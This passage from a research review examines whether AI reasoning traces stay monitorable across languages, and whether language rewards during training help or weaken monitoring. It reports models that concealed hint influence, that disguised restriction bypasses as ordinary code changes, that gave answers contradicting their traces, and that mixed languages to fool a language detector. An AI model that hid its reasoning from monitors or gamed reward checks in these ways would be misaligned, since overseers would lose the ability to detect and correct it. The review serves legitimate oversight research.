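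Newer results show that monitoring depends heavily on the length of the trace. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its traces than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter traces that left out evidence. Some were empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer traces of similar length. Differences in length could also distort a comparison between languages. In tests by Marjanović and colleagues, for example, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote no trace for Chinese questions.

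Small differences in wording also affect what a monitor catches. When Astra got round a restriction in a coding task, it often described the workaround as normal code modularisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the restriction. This is partly why the monitor missed more of Astra's cheating. A translator could have the same effect by choosing slightly milder words.

A comparison between languages also needs enough cases in which the model misbehaves. Guan and colleagues describe an earlier result that seemed to show models becoming harder to monitor late in training. By then the hints rarely changed the models' answers, so many of the apparent cases of misbehaviour were noise. OpenAI now withholds a result from such a test if fewer than 10% of the problems show a detectable effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* uses a threshold of 5%. If a hint often sways a model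 in English but hardly ever in Telugu, similar noise could lower the Telugu score.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model score traces from 0 to 4, separately for legibility (whether the user can follow the trace) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning that the answer needs). A trace written entirely in a different language from the prompt scores 0 for legibility, because the researchers assume that the user is the first person to check it. It can still score 4 for coverage if its translation contains all the steps.

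On hard benchmarks, five models averaged between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum for legibility, and between 95% and 99% for coverage. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% for legibility although it occasionally switched to Chinese. The scores include only correct answers, and no model was trying to hide anything, so the conditions were favourable. A legibility score of 0 doesn't mean a monitor would fail, since the monitor may be able to read a language that the user can't.

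### How much the answer depends on the trace

A monitor can learn more from a trace that determines the answer than from one that has no influence on it. To see whether this varies by language, Zhao and colleagues gave models grade-school maths problems in eleven languages and made them reason in the language of the question. They then changed a number in the last sentence of each trace and asked for the answer. These are the shares of answers that matched the wrong number, for four models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output and one from Alibaba:

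| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 71% | 59% | 53% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 50% | 54% | 62% | 59% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 56% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their traces more in other languages than in English. This fits the results for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models from the DeepSeek series. But the smallest model relied on its trace about as much in English as in German, and the largest relied on it least in Chinese. Except in Telugu (20%), Qwen3-32B rarely copied the wrong number, possibly because it had already seen the problems in training.

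Removing the last third of each trace lowered R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy by 26 percentage points in English, 30 in German, 21 in French and 14 in Chinese, so English did not stand out as it had in the first test. In Telugu, accuracy rose from about 18% to 40%, which suggests that the ends of those traces did more harm than good. English may stand out in the first test because the model is better at noticing a wrong number in English and redoing the calculation. That would be a difference in skill, not in how faithfully the trace reflects the model's reasoning.

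Swapping traces between languages changed accuracy. With R1-Qwen-14B, accuracy on Telugu questions reached 87% when the model received Chinese traces, while accuracy on Chinese questions fell to 40% with Telugu traces. Swahili traces led to 26% accuracy on Swahili questions and 33% on the same questions in English. Accuracy therefore depended heavily on both the content of the trace and the language of the question.

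All these tests measure how strongly the trace is connected to the answer, which is closer to I(O; Z | X) than to I(Y; Z | X). The maths problems gave the models no reason to misbehave. A model could depend entirely on its Swahili trace for the arithmetic and still not mention that it took the answer from a hint.

Traces may also contain fewer explicit steps in some languages. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that, on the same kind of maths problems, traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B showed more planning, checking and backtracking when the model reasoned in English than when it used the language of the question. A monitor therefore has less to read in other languages, though the model may simply not have taken the missing steps.

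### Answers that form before the trace is finished

If a model settles on an answer before it writes its reasoning, the reasoning may not show how it got there. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested for this in eleven languages by cutting traces off at different points and asking for an immediate answer. With no trace, R1-Qwen-32B solved around a fifth of the grade-school problems on the first attempt in English, French and Chinese.

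A correct early answer doesn't show hidden reasoning if the model has already written the answer down. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated

score = ∫₀¹ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr

Here a(r) is the share of problems the model solves after seeing a fraction r of its trace, and g(r) is the share of those solved problems whose answer already appears in the visible part. Suppose the model solves 60% of the problems after seeing half the trace, and the answer is already visible in a third of those. That point contributes 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, and the score averages these values over the whole trace.

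On the grade-school problems, R1-Qwen-32B scored 0.53 in English, between 0.44 and 0.52 in most other languages, and 0.30 in Swahili and Telugu. Liu and colleagues conclude that hidden reasoning is weaker in languages with little training text. But the score also falls when the model solves fewer problems. Dividing it by the average of a(r) gives the share of correct early answers that the model had not yet written down. This share is 71% in English (0.53 / 0.75) and 79% in Swahili (0.30 / 0.38), so when the model gets a problem right early, it is at least as likely in Swahili as in English to have done so without writing the answer.

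Problem difficulty affected the score more clearly than language did. On competition problems the score was 0.06 in English and lower in every other language. The corresponding share in English was 33%, less than half the share on the easy problems, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the whole drop. Accuracy in Swahili and Telugu was too close to zero for a similar comparison.

Some early answers came from memory. Liu and colleagues took problems that the models had solved without a trace, changed one number in each, and again allowed no trace. The models gave the old answer about 30% of the time, though it was still correct for roughly a tenth of the edited problems. Recalled answers and hidden reasoning pose the same difficulty for a monitor, because in both cases the trace doesn't show where the answer came from.

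R1-Qwen-32B had nearly the same score for early answers in German (0.51) as in English, yet in the earlier test it copied the wrong number far more often in German. It is therefore unlikely that the model ignored the wrong numbers in English mainly because its answers formed earlier.

By contrast, Nemotron-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its trace and then kept reflecting. A monitor would see the answer early but might spend most of its effort on text that didn't change it.

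### Misleading hints in thirteen languages

In May 2026, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues reported a much larger multilingual test, with 16 models and 13 languages, in *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*. They added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was A. A simple hint pointed directly to C. A complex hint was an instruction to number the options from zero and calculate (K + Q) mod 4, the remainder when K + Q is divided by 4. If the letters stand for their places in the alphabet, also counted from zero, the sum is 10 + 16 = 26 and the remainder is 2, which is option C.

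When a model chose C, the researchers judged whether its trace faithfully showed that the hint was the reason. On average, they judged 95.9% of these traces unfaithful. They conclude that monitoring breaks down across languages, most severely in those with little training text.

Without an English rate for comparison, the average can't show that monitoring is worse in other languages. The project's summary gives no separate figure for English, and reports that most combinations of model and language are close to the maximum. If English is also close to the maximum, other languages can't be much worse. The result would then reflect the hints, or how the researchers judged the traces, more than the language.

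The rate also leaves out every case in which the model did not choose C. If a hint sways a model on five questions out of 100 and its trace conceals this every time, the rate is 100%, although the hint had no effect on the other 95 questions.

Some models may also choose C by mistake. A model that guesses at random among four options will pick C a quarter of the time, whatever the hint says. A judge could then count its trace as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the hint had no influence. Such mistakes should be most common in the languages a model handles worst. Onyame and colleagues found that, when hints were complex and the language had little training text, more of the changed answers were B or D. A model that followed the hint correctly wouldn't give those answers, so some of the choices of C are probably due to confusion too.

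Several of the published examples discuss the hint openly. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 works out that A is correct, then tries four ways of interpreting K and Q. The first, which is the intended one, takes K as 10 and Q as 16 and gives C. The model chooses C because two of the four attempts give that answer. Onyame and colleagues call this deceptive because the model dismissed the attempts that gave other answers. The reasoning is bad, but a monitor asked whether the hint influenced the answer would almost certainly notice that it did.

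This kind of trace appears to be common. The researchers attribute 67% of failures to "procedural exploitation", in which the model mentions the hint in its trace but distorts the calculation to reach C. If that figure covers all the failures, a monitor that looked only for mentions of the hint would flag at least two thirds of them.

Another example poses a more serious problem for monitors. In its trace, GPT-OSS-120B works out that the answer is A, rejects the hint as nonsense and gives A as its final answer. It then gives the user C. Nothing in the trace indicates that the model will switch to C, though a monitor that also saw the answer would detect the contradiction.

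Onyame and colleagues also examined GPT-OSS-120B's internals and found that C, the hinted answer, often became probable within the first 15% of the text the model generated. When the hint is simple, this is weak evidence of concealment, because the prompt has just named C, which would probably make C more likely even in a model that went on to explain the hint's influence honestly.

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found much less concealment in a test with English hints. Dhoot repeated an experiment, originally run only on Google's Gemini models, with 11 models from six families. Dhoot measured concealment as how often a model followed a hint without disclosing it, minus how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was at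 most 5 points, and models that followed a complex hint usually wrote out the calculation.

Dhoot kept only questions that a model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. This filter roughly halved the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to follow complex hints, which supports the suspicion that ordinary mistakes can pass for hint-following.

In another experiment with five kinds of calculation, no model concealed a hint in more than 30% of the cases where it followed one. Models mostly wrote out the calculation even when they could have solved it without writing anything. These results conflict with the near-total concealment that Onyame and colleagues report for complex hints. Much of the conflict probably comes from different definitions, because Dhoot counted a trace as open if it carried out the calculation, and Claude Haiku's trace would meet that standard.

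Dhoot's test used only 60 questions per model, and it can't show whether models ignored complex hints because they were unwilling to follow them or unable to decode them. To find out whether language matters, researchers could apply Dhoot's measure to the same questions in English and Swahili, keeping only questions the model can answer in both.

### Translating traces before monitoring

These experiments measure how informative the traces are or how the agent uses them. None measures how the same monitor's detection rate changes when only the language of the trace changes. In the closest evidence on translation, Zhao and colleagues translated traces into English with Google Translate before giving them back to R1-Qwen-14B. When the traces were originally in Swahili or Telugu, the model was usually more accurate with the translation than with the original.

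Translation adds no new reasoning, so the model had probably failed to use some of what the traces already contained. A monitor that reads English better than Swahili might benefit in the same way. But judging intentions is harder than following a calculation, and a translation can preserve every number while losing the difference between bypassing a restriction and reorganising code. Translating every trace also takes time and money, and the delay matters if the monitor has to stop an action before it happens.

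An experiment could separate the two causes of missed misbehaviour. Researchers would collect English traces from an agent whose cheating they can confirm in the code it writes, have people translate the traces into several languages, and run the same monitor on every version. Because the agent's behaviour would be the same in each version, a fall in detection would come from how well the monitor reads the language or from flaws in the translation.

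They would then have the agent reason in each language, and the monitor would read English translations of those traces. A fall in detection in this test would mean that the agent had written less about its cheating or that the translation had lost what it wrote. In the invented example, detection would be poor for Thai in the first test and for Swahili in the second.

The researchers would also have to count false alarms. A monitor might treat any non-English text as suspicious, which would raise its detection rate in Thai but flag many benign traces. Multiplying the true positive and true negative rates, as OpenAI does, would reveal this problem.

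One version of the experiment should also show the monitor the agent's actions, because a rigged test can be visible in the code whatever language the agent reasons in. Language probably matters more when the misbehaviour leaves no such record, for example when a model gives worse advice because a hint swayed it.

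## Keeping the trace readable, and what it costs

Developers can keep a trace in one language by rewarding the model for using that language, penalising it for switching to another, or training it on examples. DeepSeek's reward grew with the share of words in the chosen language and slightly lowered coding performance. Later methods are stricter, and some lower performance more.

### Rewards that allow no mixing

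Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, made the right language a condition for earning any reward. A program detects the languages in the trace and the answer. If it finds anything but the language of the question, or if the output has the wrong format, the reward is −1. Otherwise the reward is

reward = correctness × (1 + alignment)

Correctness is 1 or 0. Alignment is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the intermediate results match those in an English trace that the model wrote for the same problem. A correct answer therefore earns between 1 and 2 if the reasoning is in the right language and −1 if it is in the wrong one.

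Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a Japanese problem, four in English and four in Japanese. Three of the English attempts and two of the Japanese ones are correct. If alignment is 0, the mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. Every English trace then has an advantage of −0.90, a correct Japanese trace +1.51, and a wrong Japanese trace +0.30. Training therefore makes even the wrong Japanese traces more likely and the correct English ones less likely.

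Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned two small DeepSeek models on traces in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, then applied reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also tried a softer reward, which gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language. These are averages over the five languages on a maths benchmark:

| Reward | 1.5B model, right language | 1.5B model, accuracy | 7B model, right language | 7B model, accuracy |
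|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 65.9% |
| Soft language bonus | 0% | 46.8% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| All-or-nothing | 99.2% | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% |
| All-or-nothing, second round | 99.5% | 42.7% | 99.4% | 61.8% |

The soft bonus can offset an accuracy gap of only about 11 percentage points (0.1 / 0.9). If English traces are more accurate by a wider margin, they still get a higher reward. This may be why the bonus failed completely with the smaller model.

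After one round, the all-or-nothing reward lowered accuracy by about 14 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger one, compared with rewarding only correct answers. The second round recovered part of the loss, but it also gave these models more training. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the finished models solved more problems in the user's language than the original models had solved in any language. But the originals did not get this reinforcement learning, so the top row is the fairer comparison.

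Removing only the language condition from the smaller model's reward raised its average accuracy over ten languages from 39.9% to 50.5%, but the model stopped using any of the five training languages. Even with the condition, training did not always teach the model to match the question's language when that language was not in the training set. The smaller model matched Spanish and Vietnamese questions almost every time, but matched Arabic ones only 33% of the time after the first round and 11% after the second.

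### When a penalty rewards wrong answers

In *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia's researchers used a different penalty for switching languages at each stage of training. In the stage based on human preferences, a reward model scored answers on a scale with no fixed limits. If a response to an English prompt contained any non-English text, it received a score 10 points below the lowest in the batch. In maths training, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and any trace that switched languages −1.

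In coding, the same penalty of −1 made the model's programs worse, so the researchers changed it to 0, the reward for a program that fails its tests. They suspect that the harsher penalty encouraged wrong answers. Suppose four of eight attempts mix languages and the other four are entirely in English but wrong. With a penalty of −1, the wrong English programs have an advantage of +1, so training makes them more likely. With a penalty of 0, all eight rewards are equal and training changes nothing.

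The researchers also removed non-English questions from the maths data because those questions increased language mixing. Their approach keeps traces in English, which helps a monitor that reads English but does little for someone who wants a trace in Greek.

### Fooling the language detector

A language reward depends on a program that recognises languages, and a model can learn to pass its check without doing what the developer wants. Wang and colleagues, who developed the method of gradually replacing English with the target language, found an example of this when they trained Alibaba's Qwen3 base models with the *Think Natively* method.

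They asked one of the resulting models, in Thai, for the probability that 1/n has a finite decimal expansion when n is a random odd number below 2010. The model got the right answer, but its trace switched between Thai, English and Chinese, often within a sentence. The detector still classified the whole text as Thai with a probability above 99.9999%. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by including enough Thai, while still using words from the languages it reasons in best.

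The alignment rating probably contributed to this behaviour, because it rewards a trace for reproducing the results of an English one. The researchers saw little of the behaviour when they used a similar detector with only a soft language bonus. Part of the problem may therefore be the combination of a crude language check and a strong incentive to imitate English reasoning.

The difference shows up on a stricter measure, for which Wang and colleagues counted only answers that were correct and had at least a given share of their steps in the right language. When they raised the required share from 80% to 95%, the score for the *Think Natively* method fell from 38.2% to 22.9%, while their own method's fell only from 37.9% to 34.3%. The larger drop also casts some doubt on the original study's figures of 99% in the right language, because Zhang and colleagues measured them with the same kind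 of detector that the reward used.

Checking each line separately makes mixing harder to hide, but a model could still put most of its English into one long line. The researchers checked their own method for this. Its longest lines were longer than those produced with the soft bonus in four of the five languages, but a second language model found mixing in at most 1.6% of the longest lines. A reward based on the share of words in the target language, like DeepSeek's, would have penalised the Thai trace for each foreign word, but a model could raise that share with filler. Adding 800 words of Thai filler to a trace with 100 Thai and 100 English words raises its Thai share from 50% to 90%.

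### What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each contribute

Fine-tuning on example traces needs no language detector during training, but a model can learn the language and still reason badly. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned this way wrote 96% of its steps in Japanese on one set of Japanese maths questions, but answered 0.6% of the questions correctly because it kept repeating itself. Reinforcement learning with the soft bonus raised accuracy to 67% and kept 92% of the steps in Japanese. When only correct answers were rewarded, accuracy reached 76%, but almost no steps were in Japanese.

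The Greek study, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, separates the two stages in more detail. Its researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Nvidia on pairs of Greek and English problems, each with a reasoning trace in the same language as the problem. Before fine-tuning, the models mixed Greek with English when they reasoned about Greek questions. Fine-tuning raised the share of these traces that were at least 90% Greek from 0% to 97–98%.

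The effect on accuracy is unclear. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored 73.7% on Greek questions, compared with 80.6% for the original. But when the researchers trained another version three times, changing only the random seed, it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, so a seven-point difference could be chance. All three runs produced Greek traces, so the change in language was much more reliable than any change in accuracy. In another test, which varied only the trace language and kept the questions and answer language the same, accuracy differed by 1.4 points, which was also small enough to be chance. These models are larger than those in *Think Natively*, and many of the questions were easier.

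Fine-tuning also introduced faults. The Qwen model omitted the requested final line from 24% of its Greek answers and put the answer inside the trace in 3.5% of cases. Reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts then reduced these rates to 2.5% and 0%. It rewarded correct answers, the right format and finishing within the length limit. A copy that received random rewards hardly changed, so the improvement depended on what was rewarded and not merely on more training.

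The traces remained 98% Greek even though this version had no language reward, but in *Think Natively*, rewarding only correct answers eliminated the training languages from the traces. The most likely explanation is that the Greek model almost never wrote English traces for Greek questions, so training had few English traces to reward over Greek ones. Even after fine-tuning, the smaller *Think Natively* model used the question's language in less than a quarter of its responses. The Greek training was also short and was run only once per reward, and longer training might have brought English back.

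Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, so a Greek trace can be more expensive. OpenAI's model used a median of 396 tokens before fine-tuning and 640 afterwards. Qwen's traces became much shorter, with the median falling from 1,788 tokens to 586. A shorter trace costs less but may give a monitor less evidence, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. The Greek study did not test whether shorter traces had this effect.

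### A trace for the user or for the monitor

The Greek study treats an English trace as a defect, because a Greek user may not be able to read, check or correct it. Users also have information that a monitor lacks. Suppose a Greek shopkeeper asks which tax rate applies to a sale, and the model wrongly treats the sale as wholesale. The shopkeeper could spot the mistake in a Greek trace, but a monitor looking for misconduct would have no reason to flag it.

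The argument for having a model reason in the language its monitor reads best is that the monitor has to read every trace, sometimes before the model can act. Today's monitors probably read English best, and developers have tested them mostly in English. Using one language for all traces would also make detection rates and false alarms easier to compare. Models often reason more accurately in English too, at least on hard maths.

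Translation can help whichever reader has trouble with the trace's language, but the amount of work differs. If a model reasons in Greek, the developer may have to translate every trace for the monitor. If it reasons in English, the developer only has to translate the traces that users ask to see. Many users see only a summary, which the provider can write in Greek, but a summary may leave out a mistake that the user would have noticed in the full trace.

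The monitor's language seems better for an agent that acts on its own, because users seldom read its trace before it acts. The case for the user's language is stronger when the model gives advice and the user decides what to do with it, especially if the advice depends on local facts.

A developer whose model normally reasons in Greek may not be able to switch it to English for audits. In the Greek study, instructions to reason in English about Greek questions worked on 63% of questions for OpenAI's model, 45% for Qwen and none for the two Nvidia models. Instructions to reason in Greek about English questions worked at least 84% of the time for all four. Compliance with the English instructions varied even though the models had the same kind of fine-tuning, so a developer would have to test each model separately. Rewarding Qwen for following such instructions raised its compliance on Greek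 questions from 45% to 54%, short of the 60% target set in advance.

### Whether a language reward teaches concealment

Training directly on traces is risky because a model's traces can improve while its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a developer lowers the reward whenever a trace mentions rigging a test. The model can avoid the penalty by not rigging the test or by not mentioning it. If rigging tests still earns rewards, training may teach the model to rig them without mentioning it in the trace.

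Rewarding a model only for the language of its trace doesn't encourage it to hide a plan to rig the tests, because that plan earns the same reward as an honest one if both are in Greek. This makes the reward much safer than one for traces that look harmless, but it could still weaken the link between the trace and the answer. A model that reasons poorly in Greek might do more of its reasoning internally and write a Greek explanation that plays little part in reaching the answer.

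Some training on the language of the trace also grades its content. The alignment rating in *Think Natively* can double the reward for a correct answer if the steps resemble those in the English trace. A model that already knows the answer could get a higher reward by writing those steps, whether or not it used them. The rating improved the smaller model's average accuracy from 35.8% to 39.9%, so the steps probably helped it reach its answers. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia hid the trace from their reward model in the preference stage, but if the model being trained never finished thinking, the reward model received the whole unfinished text.

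Grading traces to a limited extent may do little harm. OpenAI investigated its accidental grading of traces and concluded that it was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The incident did not involve a language reward, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of one.

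Researchers could test the risk by training two copies of a model on the same Greek examples and tasks, with a language reward for only one of them. They would then add misleading hints to questions and compare how often each copy's Greek traces mention that a hint changed the answer. If the traces from the copy with the language reward did so less often, the reward would have made them less faithful.

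### What readable language does not secure

A model that can control its trace could leave out incriminating plans and still write clear English. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) measured this ability in 13 models with over 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lower case, avoiding certain words or ending every sentence with a given word. The models followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. They often detected that they were breaking an instruction but continued to break it.

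The accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions such as "solve this genetics problem without writing 'chromosome' in your chain of thought" 5% of the time. Larger models had somewhat more control, and longer reasoning reduced it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased control only slightly.

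OpenAI considers the low scores reassuring but warns that a model's ability to follow instructions about its trace is only a proxy for its ability to hide a plan. The scores also depend on which feature of the trace the model is asked to control. In the Greek study, two models could change the language of their traces about half the time, far more often than the models in OpenAI's tests could follow instructions. The models and tasks differ, but changing language may be one of the easier ways for a model to affect what a monitor understands.

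Results conflict on how reinforcement learning affects control. During maths training, the control score of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell more than tenfold. OpenAI's November 2026 study of the model lifecycle found that reinforcement learning could increase control. The difference may depend on what training rewards. A reward for correct maths does not train a model to follow instructions about its trace, while the Greek researchers' reward for obeying language instructions increased this kind of control.

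*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a LessWrong post by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues about the same tests, includes one researcher's related guess that earlier Claude models may have had more control because their training put pressure on their traces. If so, rewarding a trace's form could teach a model skills it might later use to hide its reasoning. Nobody has shown that a language reward has this effect.

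Readable language also can't reveal reasoning that a model never writes down. The November study found that stronger base models solved more problems without writing a trace. Architecture could increase this ability further. A looped model runs some layers repeatedly before writing the next token, so it depends less on the trace as working memory than the models Korbak and colleagues described. Press reports say GPT-6 Astra has such a design, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this.

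### What developers would disclose

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers regularly publish evidence on whether monitoring still works. They chose five indicators from 21 candidates:

- access to raw traces and details of the model's architecture for qualified outsiders
- a legibility score for the traces
- scores on a range of faithfulness tests
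- the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor
- how much better a monitor does with the trace than with the model's actions alone

Davies and Bearman's audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that no company reports all five, though at least one company has reported each of them. Disclosure would make a decline visible and give developers a reason to prevent it. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging that the model was much harder to monitor, and Davies and Bearman accept that the risk to a developer's reputation may not be enough to prevent a decline.

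For legibility, developers would have to publish a score, based on standard criteria, for how easily a person can follow the reasoning. The first version of the proposal, from July 2026, asked instead for the share of tokens that a classifier recognises as human language. The new measure is better suited to the problems described above. The mixed Thai trace would have scored well on the old measure because every word in it belongs to a human language, but most readers would struggle to follow it.

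The proposal leaves the exact tests to developers, to let them adopt better methods and to make gaming a fixed test harder, but this also makes scores harder to compare. For example, an evaluator who reads only English may find a Greek trace useless even if it is clear to a Greek speaker. Developers could address this by stating which languages their evaluators know and reporting a separate score for each language the model reasons in. Outsiders would need the raw traces to check those scores.
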